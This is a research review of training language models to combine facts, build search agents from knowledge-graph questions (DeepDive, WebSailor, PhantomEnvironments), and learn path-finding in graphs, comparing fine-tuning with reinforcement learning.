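Qwen2.5 improved enormously when trained without any reward for correct answers. Its original HotpotQA score of 2 mostly reflected a failure to present answers properly, so measuring other training against that score would greatly exaggerate how much it improved the model's reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B hardly changed in the same test, so its gains from PhantomWiki and GSM-Infinite are much more convincing.

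The researchers conclude that all of the gains for the two Qwen3 models and Phi-4-mini-reasoning must come from learning to combine facts, which is too strong for Qwen3-1.7B. That model's HotpotQA score rose by about 5 points with the format reward and by 7.3 points after training on arithmetic. Practice with the format could therefore account for most of the gain from arithmetic, although the 5-point rise could be partly chance because each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

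The control also doesn't explain why Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost 18 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If a model always uses the markers, all its answers get the same reward, so training should barely change it. However, the researchers cut off answers at 4,096 tokens during training, and an answer that hasn't reached the markers by then gets no reward. The format reward may therefore have taught the model to finish sooner by reasoning less.

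### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

GSM-Infinite supplies a worked solution for every problem, which allowed Kabra and colleagues to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same problems.

| Model and training | New arithmetic problems | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 2.4% | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuning | 77.4% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 47.9 |
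| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 13.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning | 77.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 66.6 |

Fine-tuning did not improve the larger model's performance on real questions, but the smaller model gained 4.3 points, about a third of its gain from reinforcement learning. The paper nevertheless reports that fine-tuning did not improve performance on these questions. Given the standard errors, part of the 4.3-point gain could be chance, and the format reward alone had added about 2 points.

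The smaller model did better at the arithmetic it had practised after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, but worse at HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with ScaleLogic's deductions. Success on the training task is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on other tasks.

One possible reason is the style of the solutions. GSM-Infinite's program writes each solution as a series of short equations, with a letter for each quantity. A fine-tuned model learns to write this way, which is of little use for a question about a film director. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, so it can keep a style that also works on other kinds of questions. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) offers preliminary evidence for the more general explanation that reinforcement learning strengthens skills a model already has, while fine-tuning replaces old skills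 with new ones.

The model trained with reinforcement learning also had more material to learn from. It learned from 160,000 attempts, 16 for each of 10,000 problems, whereas the fine-tuned model saw 10,000 solutions. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct attempts would show whether the wording of the solutions or the training method matters more. The researchers made this comparison only with arithmetic, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on worked PhantomWiki solutions would transfer better.

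If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing skills, practising on invented worlds may have made the models more consistent at combining facts rather than taught them how to do it. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning had already trained extensively on synthetic reasoning problems. Users would benefit either way, but if the models only became more consistent, those that already combine facts reliably should gain less.

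### Longer chains and intermediate answers

Kabra and colleagues also tested the models on questions about new PhantomWiki worlds and on new arithmetic problems, some longer than any in training. The models improved at every length as training went on. They can't have done this by memorising the people in the training worlds, because the test worlds contained different people.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments on implicit reasoning, each additional hop needed several times as many training questions. Here, 10,000 questions covered every length from one to nine hops and also helped with longer chains. The main difference is that the models here wrote out their steps, so they could repeat the same procedure for each hop. They also had the facts in the prompt.

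A model can reach the right final answer through wrong steps, so the researchers also checked how often the models' reasoning traces contained the correct answers to the intermediate questions, which MuSiQue and CofCA provide. These answers appeared more often as training progressed, on both PhantomWiki and GSM-Infinite, though the increase was smaller for the larger models on CofCA.

Like the path reward of Kansal and Jha, this check doesn't measure whether a trace uses a name correctly. But Kabra and colleagues never rewarded models for mentioning intermediate answers, so the models had no incentive to list names without using them. This makes the increase better evidence of improved reasoning than a high path reward would be. Longer traces could still explain some of the increase, since a model that writes more is more likely to mention any given name.

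### Comparison with real questions

Training the same models on 10,000 questions from either HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue worked better than training them on PhantomWiki. Each set helped most on its own test, which suggests that part of its advantage came from learning that test's style of question and answer. Real questions also have more varied language than PhantomWiki's templates.

PhantomWiki's advantage is that it produces questions quickly and with little human work. Gong and colleagues used it to generate a world of 100,000 people, with articles and questions, in under six minutes on eight processor cores, whereas people had to write or check many of the real questions. Qwen3-0.6B was still improving on all the real tests at the end of its 10,000 invented questions, so a larger set might narrow the gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B levelled off early, as expected if much of its improvement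 came from learning the format.

### Larger models

Results were less consistent for two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which did well on the tests before training. Kabra and colleagues suggest this may be because a shortage of memory limited them to eight answers per question for Qwen3-4B and four for Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained each of these models only once per generator, compared with twice for the smaller ones.

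Memory limits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Phi-4-mini-reasoning also has 4 billion parameters and trained with eight answers per question, yet the researchers count it among the models that improved consistently. It started from a HotpotQA score of only 48. How well a model could already combine facts may matter more. If so, current frontier models would gain little from these particular questions, though harder problems might still help them. The setting also matters, since in *PhantomEnvironments*, Qwen2.5-7B improved on every test when it had to search for the articles itself.

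### Transfer to mathematics and code

Other researchers have found that training on puzzles can improve a model's performance in mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on constraint puzzles, which require filling a grid so that every condition holds. The researchers gave it 32 attempts at each problem in OlymMATH-Hard, a set of very difficult competition problems. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 16% to 36%.

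This measure counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so a model that had only become more consistent would gain little. The rise from 16% to 36% is therefore some evidence that puzzles can extend what a model is able to solve. It also shows that training data doesn't need entities or relations to transfer to hard problems. However, the training combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning could do alone.

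Practising one kind of reasoning can also make models worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on knights-and-knaves problems improved mathematics but made models worse at writing code. Training on code improved coding but lowered mathematics scores. Kabra and colleagues measured transfer to real tasks only with multi-hop questions whose facts were all in the prompt, so it is unknown whether their models became better at planning or worse at other tasks, such as coding.

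## Training search agents on questions drawn from graphs

Kabra and colleagues put all the evidence in the prompt, so their models only had to find and combine it. A search agent starts with just the question. It writes a short thought, sends a query to a search engine or opens a page, reads the result, and repeats this until it answers. At every step it must decide what to look up next, whether to give up on a line of search, and whether it has enough evidence to answer.

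Many multi-hop questions require few such choices. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) notes that these questions usually take one or two rounds of search because each step is obvious. To find out where Clara's friend lives, an agent looks up Clara, learns that her friend is Emil, and then looks up Emil. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, is much harder because its questions describe things vaguely and offer no clear place to start.

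In an example from *LiteResearcher* (2026), an agent had to name an author from six biographical clues that no single page contained. It first used the common clues to rule out more than 20 authors, then switched to the rarest one, a childhood nightmare about a wolf. It reasoned that such a detail would come from an interview, searched for it directly, and found the author, Melissa Marr. The whole search took 35 queries and 47 page visits.

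### Turning a path into a hard question

Few existing questions are this difficult, so researchers generate new ones from graphs. A program follows a path of several steps through a graph, a language model makes the names and dates along the path vaguer, and the question asks for something at the end of it. Suppose the graph of Clara's family also records that Anton was a baker born in 1934 and that Clara is a lawyer.

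| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk | Anton → Boris → Clara → Emil → Porto |
| Plain question | Where does the friend of Anton's granddaughter Clara live? |
| Blurred question | A baker born in the 1930s has a granddaughter who practises law. In which city does her friend live? |

The blurred question leaves out the two names the agent could have searched for, so the agent has to guess who the baker might be, check the guess against the other clues, and try someone else if it fails. Blurring can go too far, since many families might fit this description. A usable question needs enough clues to single out one answer.

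### DeepDive

Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) built the questions for *DeepDive* from two public graphs, one based on Wikipedia (KILT) and one covering researchers and their publications (AMiner). Their program took five to nine steps through a graph and visited only entities with four to eight links, because heavily linked entities make the answer too easy to guess. A language model picked each next entity from the candidates so that the path made sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro then blurred the details, for example by turning a date into a range. Finally, GPT-4o tried each question four times with basic search tools, and the researchers discarded any it solved.

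This left 3,250 questions. The researchers used about a third for supervised fine-tuning, with Claude 4 Sonnet supplying 858 successful example searches, and the rest for reinforcement learning. The reward was

$$R = r - 0.1\,S,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the answer is right and every step has the correct format, and 0 otherwise. $S$ measures how many words the agent's queries have in common, so the agent loses a little for repeating itself.

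QwQ-32B, the original model, scored 1.3% on BrowseComp with browsing tools. Fine-tuning raised this to 9.5% and reinforcement learning to 15.3%. A 9-billion-parameter model gained much less from reinforcement learning, rising from 5.6% to 6.3%.

The trained agent was still poor at knowing when to stop, and its long searches were often a sign that it was lost. Lu and colleagues had it answer each question in a sample of BrowseComp eight times. Choosing the answer that took the fewest searches and page visits scored 24.8%, compared with 18.8% for a majority vote and 12.0% for a single attempt.

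### Replacing the graph questions

DeepDive is the only one of these web-search projects to report a direct comparison between training on graph-built questions and training on ordinary multi-hop ones. The researchers trained QwQ-32B on each kind, taking the ordinary questions from HotpotQA, and compared the results on four search tests. Both reinforcement learning runs in the table start from the model already trained on graph-built questions.

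| Training | BrowseComp sample | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | Xbench-DeepSearch | SEAL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning, HotpotQA | 4.9% | 13.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuning, graph questions | 7.5% | 19.0% | 45.5% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, HotpotQA | 9.2% | 22.7% | 47.0% | 21.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, graph questions | 12.0% | 29.7% | 50.0% | 25.5% |

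Training on graph questions produced higher scores than training on HotpotQA on every test at both stages. On three of the four tests, fine-tuning on HotpotQA still produced between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain from graph questions, probably because either kind of question teaches a model to use search tools. Reinforcement learning on HotpotQA achieved little, and on the three complete tests it left scores slightly below the fine-tuned model's starting 23.0%, 48.5% and 23.9%. The BrowseComp sample has only 266 questions, so the last two rows differ there by about seven answers.

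This comparison changes the difficulty of the questions as well as their source. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that difficulty matters more than source. People wrote roughly 3,270 hard questions without a knowledge graph. They browsed websites and hid key details, with help from OpenAI's o3 model. The same training on these questions raised the BrowseComp score to 22.2%, seven points higher than training on the graph questions did. The writers modelled their questions on BrowseComp and its subject areas, so some of that advantage may come from the similarity to the test. On SEAL-0, which is less like BrowseComp, training on their questions gave a slightly lower score than training on the graph questions.

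### WebSailor and later systems

WebSailor builds its own graph. It starts from a rare entity in Wikidata, searches the web for facts about it, and adds related entities. It then continues from either a new entity or an earlier one, so the links form a tangle rather than a single chain. Each question covers a small part of this graph. WebSailor also blurs details in the question, so an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s" and a name becomes "someone with the initial 'F'".

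Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions have more than one answer. Others may have wrong answers. One sample question asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, and the printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris.

To make the fine-tuning data, the researchers had open reasoning models solve the questions and another model rewrite their long thoughts as short ones. They kept just over 2,000 searches, all of which reached the right answer and used more than five tool calls. After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.5% on BrowseComp and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 12.0%.

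The WebSailor paper compares its training questions with those used for WebDancer, an earlier agent. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 90.2% of WebDancer's questions and 47.3% of WebSailor's. On BrowseComp, WebDancer scored 2.5%, eight points below WebSailor at the same size of 32 billion parameters. It is unknown how much of that gap comes from question difficulty, because the two projects also trained their models differently and the paper has no experiment that swaps only the questions.

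*WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added links that close loops in the graph and used more kinds of uncertainty than blurring alone. Its model scored 24.4% after fine-tuning and 35.3% after reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement over the first version depends on a longer context window. The agent scored about 16% when limited to 32,000 tokens, as in the first version.

They also tried training on BrowseComp's test questions, and report that this worked much worse than training on their synthetic ones. They give no scores, but suspect that BrowseComp is too small and irregular to learn from. If so, the number and consistency of training questions matter as well as their resemblance to the test.

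Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker*, replaced the knowledge graph with the links between web pages. Their program collected linked pages, extracted the main entities and wrote questions that described those entities only vaguely. It kept a question only if a strong model failed without any sources and succeeded when given the extracted material. The second condition removed questions whose clues didn't lead to the answer. A teacher model then searched for the answers using summaries of the pages it had already read, and a student model learned to make the same decisions from the raw pages.

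| System | Source of questions | Stage | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive, 32 billion | KILT and AMiner | Fine-tuning | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| | | Reinforcement learning | 15.3% | 29.7% |
| WebSailor, 72 billion | Graph grown from the web | Reinforcement learning | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| WebSailor-V2, 30 billion | Denser graph with loops | Fine-tuning | 24.4% | 28.3% |
| | | Reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 44.1% |
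| OpenSeeker, 30 billion | Links between web pages | Fine-tuning | 29.5% | 48.4% |

The last two systems started from newer base models than the first two, so the table can't show which source of questions works best. These scores are also well below those of the leading models, more than ten of which had passed 50% on BrowseComp by March 2026, according to Du and colleagues. Some of that progress may not come from better searching, because BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, logs and leaderboards (*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, 2026).

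Other projects still build questions from graphs but no longer treat path length as the main source of difficulty. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) argues that longer paths often lead to redundant evidence and wasted searches, and instead requires agents to check several clues against one another. *SearchArt* (2026) picks parts of a graph whose evidence is spread over many pages, and *REDSearcher* (2026) also builds tasks around scattered evidence.

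### Learning to search in a fictional world

In *PhantomEnvironments*, PhantomWiki's program generates a world of 1,000 people and about 55,000 questions of up to seven hops. A model searches articles about these people, receives three per query, and earns a reward for the correct answer. Unlike the systems above, this method uses no language model to write or blur the questions and no example searches from a teacher.

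The researchers trained four models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six question sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, the real-name and invented-name versions of SynthWorlds, and FRAMES, whose questions take 2 to 15 hops. Every model improved on every test. Llama 3.2 gained the most, as its average F1 score rose from 9.5 to 35.1. Phi-4-mini gained the least, rising from about 20 to 31. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the search commands, since Kabra and colleagues found that practice with an answer format alone could greatly improve a Qwen2.5 model's scores.

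A comparison with real training questions avoids that problem. The researchers trained the same models on 55,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the same search tool over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows F1 scores from one training run of each Qwen2.5 model.

| Test | 3 billion, fictional | 3 billion, real | 7 billion, fictional | 7 billion, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
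| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 41.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 34.8 | 25.1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 27.6 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on real questions worked better on the first three tests, which draw on the same 2018 Wikipedia. The paper reports that fictional training does better on the newer tests, but real training was slightly ahead on the version of SynthWorlds with real names. Fictional training had its largest lead on the version with invented names, whose entities are fictional like those in its training questions. FRAMES is therefore the only test about the real world on which fictional training clearly won. For Llama and Phi, real training still led on the newer tests, but by less.

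Fictional training did keep the Qwen models from relying on memory. They scored about the same on SynthWorlds with real or invented names, whereas the models trained on real questions lost 9 to 13 points when the names were invented. The Qwen models also learned to search more for questions with more hops, even in worlds whose facts they had never seen. Llama's number of searches levelled off on questions with many hops, and Phi's didn't depend on the number of hops.

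### When extra clues taught a shortcut

The researchers also varied the questions to see which kind of difficulty helped. Plain chains of relations produced most of the transfer. Adding comparisons, such as which of two people is older, helped mainly with comparison questions. Results got worse when the questions added conditions about people along the chain, such as a job, a hobby or a date of birth, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?"

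Such details are so specific that searching for the whole question often brings up the right article at once. The models learned to do this instead of breaking the question down, and kept doing it on real questions, which rarely contain such details. For example, one question was which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model trained on conditions searched for the whole question, tried several near-identical versions, and gave a wrong answer. The model trained on plain chains first found that the performer was Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him, "Hey Jude".

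This suggests why blurring details is so important in DeepDive and WebSailor. Including an exact date of birth makes a question look more complicated but makes the answer easier to search for, and changing the date to "born in the 1930s" removes that shortcut. The important property of a question is whether it can be answered without decomposing it, and counting its hops or conditions doesn't measure that.

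### Walking the graph itself

Two other projects have the agent search a knowledge graph instead of web pages. In *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026), the model names an entity and receives its most relevant triples from Freebase or Wikidata. If a path appears to lead nowhere, the model can backtrack, and the tool returns to an earlier entity and supplies another link. Wang and Yu taught the model to backtrack by inserting mistakes into correct searches and fine-tuning it on the corrected versions. They first trained the model on 500 examples, then on 2,000 questions with reinforcement learning.

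With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, KG-Reasoner answered 78.1% of ComplexWebQuestions and 93.2% of WebQSP correctly. Backtracking contributed 2.9 and 1.3 percentage points to these scores, respectively. Keeping the whole search in one continuous line of reasoning, rather than calling the model separately for each step, added more, between 7 and 12 percentage points on four tests. The reward also includes 0.5 for the first lookup and 0.3 for the second, even if the first already found the answer, so extra lookups are not evidence that the model had identified a need for them.

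Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Omne-R1*, used software to build 20 graphs from texts on subjects such as law, cooking and physics, then had DeepSeek-R1 generate roughly 73,600 questions from paths in the graphs. The trained model can search for an entity by name or list an entity's neighbours, up to seven times per question. The first stage of training used reinforcement learning on an older model, which then helped produce example searches. The second stage fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on those and other examples, and the third applied more reinforcement learning.

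On questions with three or more hops, Qwen3-14B scored 15.6% before training, 68.4% after fine-tuning and 69.3% after the last stage. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example searches. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 57.1% when it wrote out its thoughts before each step. It seems to have learned a routine for following links more than how to plan a search.

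Neither project shows that the skill carries over to tasks without a graph. Wang and Yu gave their trained models a graph on all eight tests, and Liu and colleagues tested only on questions from their own collection. DeepDive and WebSailor provide better evidence of transfer, because their agents trained on questions built from graphs and then used the open web to answer questions written by people.

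### Planning and the supply of hard questions

Searching the web involves more planning than answering from a prompt, because the agent chooses a series of actions and may have to revise its plan. But its actions don't change the web, so after a bad query, which wastes time and space in its memory, the agent can try another. The order of actions matters much less than in the earlier example of the key and the locked door.

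The reported measurements are also weak evidence of how well the agents plan. Training raised the number of tool calls DeepDive's agent made per question on the BrowseComp sample from 1.5 to about 36, but its shortest searches were the most accurate. The Qwen models matched the number of searches to the number of hops, which requires following a chain rather than choosing between strategies. The clearest examples of agents changing course are single cases that researchers selected, and nobody counted how often training produced such decisions. One case is the search for Melissa Marr. In another, from Li and colleagues, the agent took 29 steps to identify a company, succeeding after it replaced a broad search about a lawsuit with a precise one about a change of chief executive.

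There is also little sign of benefits beyond search. In *PhantomEnvironments*, the models' scores on MMLU, a general test they took without searching, changed by no more than half a point. WebSailor-V2 improved on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but it could search the web and run code during the test, and its training included extra mathematical and academic problems. None of these projects tested formal planning.

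This training does improve search, but the gains seem to come mainly from practice on questions hard enough to require a long search. Several projects create such questions without a ready-made knowledge graph. *KARL* (2026) has a model write questions from sample documents and removes those that the agent always or never answers correctly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) starts from a web page, searches for an entity it mentions, takes another entity from the page it finds, and repeats this up to ten times. Kimi-K2.6, a strong open model, answered only 43% of the resulting questions. Adding searches for the answers to 10,000 of these questions to pretraining raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, by about three points.

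Linked facts are useful for writing hard search questions, but they don't have to come from a curated graph. Pages linked by shared entities also form a path, even if nobody has stored it as triples. The main advantages of a curated graph are that a program can use it to generate questions with known answers and to set the length of the path. Human writers can do both too, but using them costs much more.

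## Training on path-finding and other graph problems

To study planning on its own, researchers train small neural networks to find routes through graphs. The nodes are labeled only with numbers and the links have no relation types, so knowledge of the world can't help. Search agents, by contrast, have to plan while coping with vague questions and unreliable web pages.

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on paths through one fixed graph. The training example "1 4 1 2 4" gives the start node 1, the target node 4, and the valid path 1 → 2 → 4. The network learns to predict the next node. At test time, it receives a new start and target and must write a valid path between them.

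Path-finding can model planning if each node represents a complete state of the world, even though no move changes the graph. In the earlier locked-door example, one node could mean "beside the door, holding the key", and picking up the key would be a link from one state to another. But the number of states grows quickly. Four different blocks can form 73 arrangements of stacks on a table, and ten blocks about 59 million. A network can memorise the four-block graph, but it will never be trained on most of the ten-block graph.

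### Why two known stretches don't join

To choose the next node, a network has to know which nodes the current one links to and which of those lead to the target. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can store both kinds of information. In their simplified version, the probability of moving from node $i$ to node $k$ when the target is $t$ is

$$P(k \mid i, t) \propto \exp(M_{ik} + V_{tk}).$$

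Training makes $M_{ik}$ high if some training path goes directly from $i$ to $k$. It makes $V_{tk}$ high if $k$ appears anywhere after the start node on a training path to $t$.

Suppose a graph has five nodes and the links 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4 and 4 → 5. The training paths are 1 → 2 → 4, 1 → 3 and 4 → 5, which together include every link. The network then has to find a path from 1 to 5. The only valid answer is 1 → 2 → 4 → 5, which joins two of the training paths. In the table, 1 means a high score and 0 means a low score.

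| Possible first move from node 1 | Seen directly after 1 | Seen on a path to 5 | Total | Total with full knowledge of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network gives the same score to the correct move, a dead end, and a move along a link that doesn't exist. It has stored the links from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 5, but not the fact that 5 can be reached from 2.

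More training on the same paths doesn't help. The loss is lowest when the network reproduces how often each node came next in the training data, so training lowers the score of any node that never came next on a path to 5. Adding the path 2 → 4 → 5 wouldn't help with the first move either, because 2 starts that path and so never comes next in it. In a larger graph, a path to 5 that started elsewhere and passed through 2 would be enough.

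Experiments with full transformers on random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes mostly agreed with this analysis. On 100-node graphs, even one-layer transformers had high overall accuracy. But accuracy was usually much lower, even with six layers, when the start and target could be connected only by joining training paths. Reachable pairs that never appeared on a training path scored about the same as unreachable pairs.

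Wang, Shen and colleagues also trained networks on the graph of 73 block arrangements, using 80% of the pairs of nodes. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was close to 100%, which shows that a network can memorize a small planning problem. But none of those pairs required joining in this sense, so the experiment did not test the limit.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, the same group (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on this task. They used a random graph of 100 nodes, trained a one-layer network on paths between about 20% of the node pairs that a path can connect, and tested it on the other pairs.

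They prove that the best possible fit under fine-tuning is

$$P(k \mid i, t) = \frac{N_{tik}}{\sum_{k'} N_{tik'}},$$

where $N_{tik}$ is the number of times the training data moves from $i$ to $k$ with target $t$. The network therefore memorises which nodes occur together. If a combination of target and current node never occurs in training, every prediction fits the data equally well. In the experiments, further fine-tuning on the same paths steadily lowered test accuracy.

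Wang, Shen and colleagues analysed policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning method that GRPO builds on. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, its loss is identical to that of fine-tuning on the valid paths the network has generated. Reinforcement learning's advantage must therefore come from the new paths. In the five-node graph, a network that chooses randomly among tied moves will sometimes write 1 → 2 → 4 → 5. Rewarding this path teaches the network that 2 leads to 5, which would also help with any other start node linked to 2.

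However, exploration can also leave the network with less varied answers. All valid paths earn the same reward, so whichever one the network happens to write more often becomes more likely, and nothing in the training restores the others. The researchers prove that, on average, the variety never recovers, even after accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100%. In the experiment, the network eventually wrote only one path for each pair, however many times they sampled it, and test accuracy fell as the variety disappeared.

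A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the probability $q_k$ of each move that the network still uses settles at

$$q_k \propto q_k^{\text{base}}\, e^{p_k/\lambda},$$

where $q_k^{\text{base}}$ is the original probability and $p_k$ is the chance that the move ends up on a valid path. Two equally good moves keep their original proportions, which preserves variety. But a bad move also keeps some probability. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the original model chose equally between a move that always succeeds and a dead end, the trained network still takes the dead end about 12% of the time. A strong penalty made it harder to learn new pairs, while having no penalty made the network forget pairs it had learned during fine-tuning. A weak penalty gave the best balance.

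### Learning the value of each move

The alternative is Q-learning, which researchers have often used for games but rarely for language models. The network learns a value for each move, equal to the immediate reward plus the value of the best move that could follow. Wang, Shen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for using a link that doesn't exist.

In the five-node graph, the move from 4 to 5 is worth 1 because it reaches the target. The move from 2 to 4 earns nothing immediately, but it is also worth 1 because the best move after it is worth 1. By the same reasoning, the move from 1 to 2 is worth 1. The move to the dead end at 3 is worth 0. The illegal jump to 5 is also worth 0, because it earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for being illegal. This breaks the tie even if the network has never written the whole path, because values spread backwards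 from the target and link parts of the path that the network tried separately.

The method also gives all valid moves the same value, which preserves variety, and it can learn from paths that another model generated. It had significantly higher test accuracy than policy gradient. But rewarding only complete valid paths reduced accuracy almost to zero. Without a penalty for illegal jumps, the network gives every node the same value, because its estimates include jumps from any node to a better one.

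The proof requires the network to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node. A graph of 100 nodes has a million of these, and the graph of ten blocks has far too many to try. The penalty also requires a program that can check which links exist, which is easy to write for blocks but not for a task such as negotiating a contract.

### Searching a graph in the prompt

All these networks had to remember one graph. A harder test of general search gives the network a new graph in each prompt, so it has to learn a search method instead of memorizing a graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed an apparently easy version of this test in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Each graph is a star, with several separate arms leaving a central node. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the node at the end of one arm, and the network has to write the path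 from the centre to that node.

Every model trained in the ordinary way failed, including a pretrained GPT-2 and a non-transformer network. On star-shaped graphs with five arms, accuracy was about 20%, the same as picking an arm at random. The models failed even though they had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs.

This happens because, in next-word training, the network sees the correct path so far when it predicts each node. From the second step onward, only one link leads outward from the current node, so the network can copy the next node from the list without considering the target. Only the first step requires search, and once the network uses this shortcut, the later steps no longer help it learn that search. To confirm this, Bachmann and Nagarajan started trained models on the wrong arm. On almost all the graphs,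 the models followed it to the end nearly every time.

The models learned the task easily when they wrote the path backwards from the target, because each node then has only one possible predecessor. Hiding the correct path during training, so that the models had to predict all its nodes from the list of links, worked on some of the easier stars, but on most the models couldn't even fit the training data.

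*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that ordinary language-model designs can learn the task from left to right. Frydenlund agrees that the shortcut absorbs the training signal but attributes the difficulty to the task's simplicity. Because a star graph involves only one choice, a network can't learn the task by learning smaller parts first. Larger and more varied graphs might therefore be easier to learn from.

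### The right training graphs, and larger ones

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) provides some evidence that how well a network learns to search graphs depends on the mix of graphs in its training data. The researchers trained a six-layer network on 883 million examples, in which the task was to name the next node on the way to a target in a graph of up to 41 nodes. In randomly generated graphs, the target is usually one or two steps away, and the network trained on these failed when it had to look further ahead. The researchers then balanced the data so that all distances were equally common and no shortcut worked. The network trained on this set was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph they tested, including star-shaped graphs.

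The network had learned a general method. At each layer, it stores the set of nodes that each node can reach, then merges these sets. If one layer has stored that 1 reaches 3 and that 3 reaches 5, the next layer can record that 1 reaches 5. The distance covered can double with each layer. This is the joining step missing from *ALPINE*, but it works on links in the prompt rather than links in memory.

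A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. When the network's size was fixed, the chance that training succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the network larger didn't reliably help on graphs of 31 nodes. Writing out the search step by step made the task easier, since three layers were then enough, but those networks also did worse on larger graphs.

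Saparov and colleagues conclude that making models bigger won't produce robust search. But their networks were tiny and trained only on search. They acknowledge that much larger models, a curriculum or looped layers might change the result, and curricula and looped layers have helped in experiments on implicit reasoning. Their finding about training data is better supported than their conclusion about size, because it comes from changing the graphs while keeping the network the same.

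### When the graph is in memory

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, that a network can learn the star task if it memorises the graph. They trained networks on every link of one giant star, in both directions, and on paths to 75% of the arms' ends. The networks then had to find paths to the other ends, having seen those paths only as separate links. They succeeded on stars with up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy, even when the path training covered only the difficult first step.

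A network can store links in two ways. If it keeps them in a lookup table, it has to chain up to ten lookups to find the arm that leads to the target. If it instead gives linked nodes similar vectors, all the nodes on an arm end up close together, and it can find the right arm in one step by picking the neighbour of the centre that lies closest to the target. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such clusters even in networks trained only on single links. When they fixed the vectors at random values, so that no clusters could form, the networks failed to find the paths.

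This weakens the claim that transformers can't join known stretches of a path. The simplified network in *ALPINE* gives each node a separate coordinate, so nodes can't form clusters. The full networks in *ALPINE* could adjust their vectors but still had trouble. This may be because Noroozizadeh and colleagues taught every link in both directions, which proved critical for large stars, and because the arms of a star never cross. In a random graph, a node lies on paths to many targets, so closeness is a less reliable guide to the next move.

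### How far ahead a network looks

A correct path doesn't show whether the network planned it in advance or found it one step at a time. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to distinguish the two using the network's internal values. They compressed these values into a small set of codes, then calculated how much the codes for the prompt revealed about the network's state at each later word.

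This information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten words for sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high for paths through a graph in the prompt. The look-ahead therefore depends on what the task requires. On short paths with two nodes between start and target, the prompt codes contained more information about the second node than the first, which suggests that the network worked backwards from the target.

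Each graph also had a second valid path and a decoy. On short paths, the prompt codes carried 7.6 times as much information about the valid path the network didn't choose as about the decoy, and the network found a complete valid path 92% of the time. On paths with four intermediate nodes, the ratio was 1.45 and the success rate was 60%. If all three paths leave the start node, choosing among them at random would succeed about 67% of the time, so the network may hardly have searched on the longer paths.

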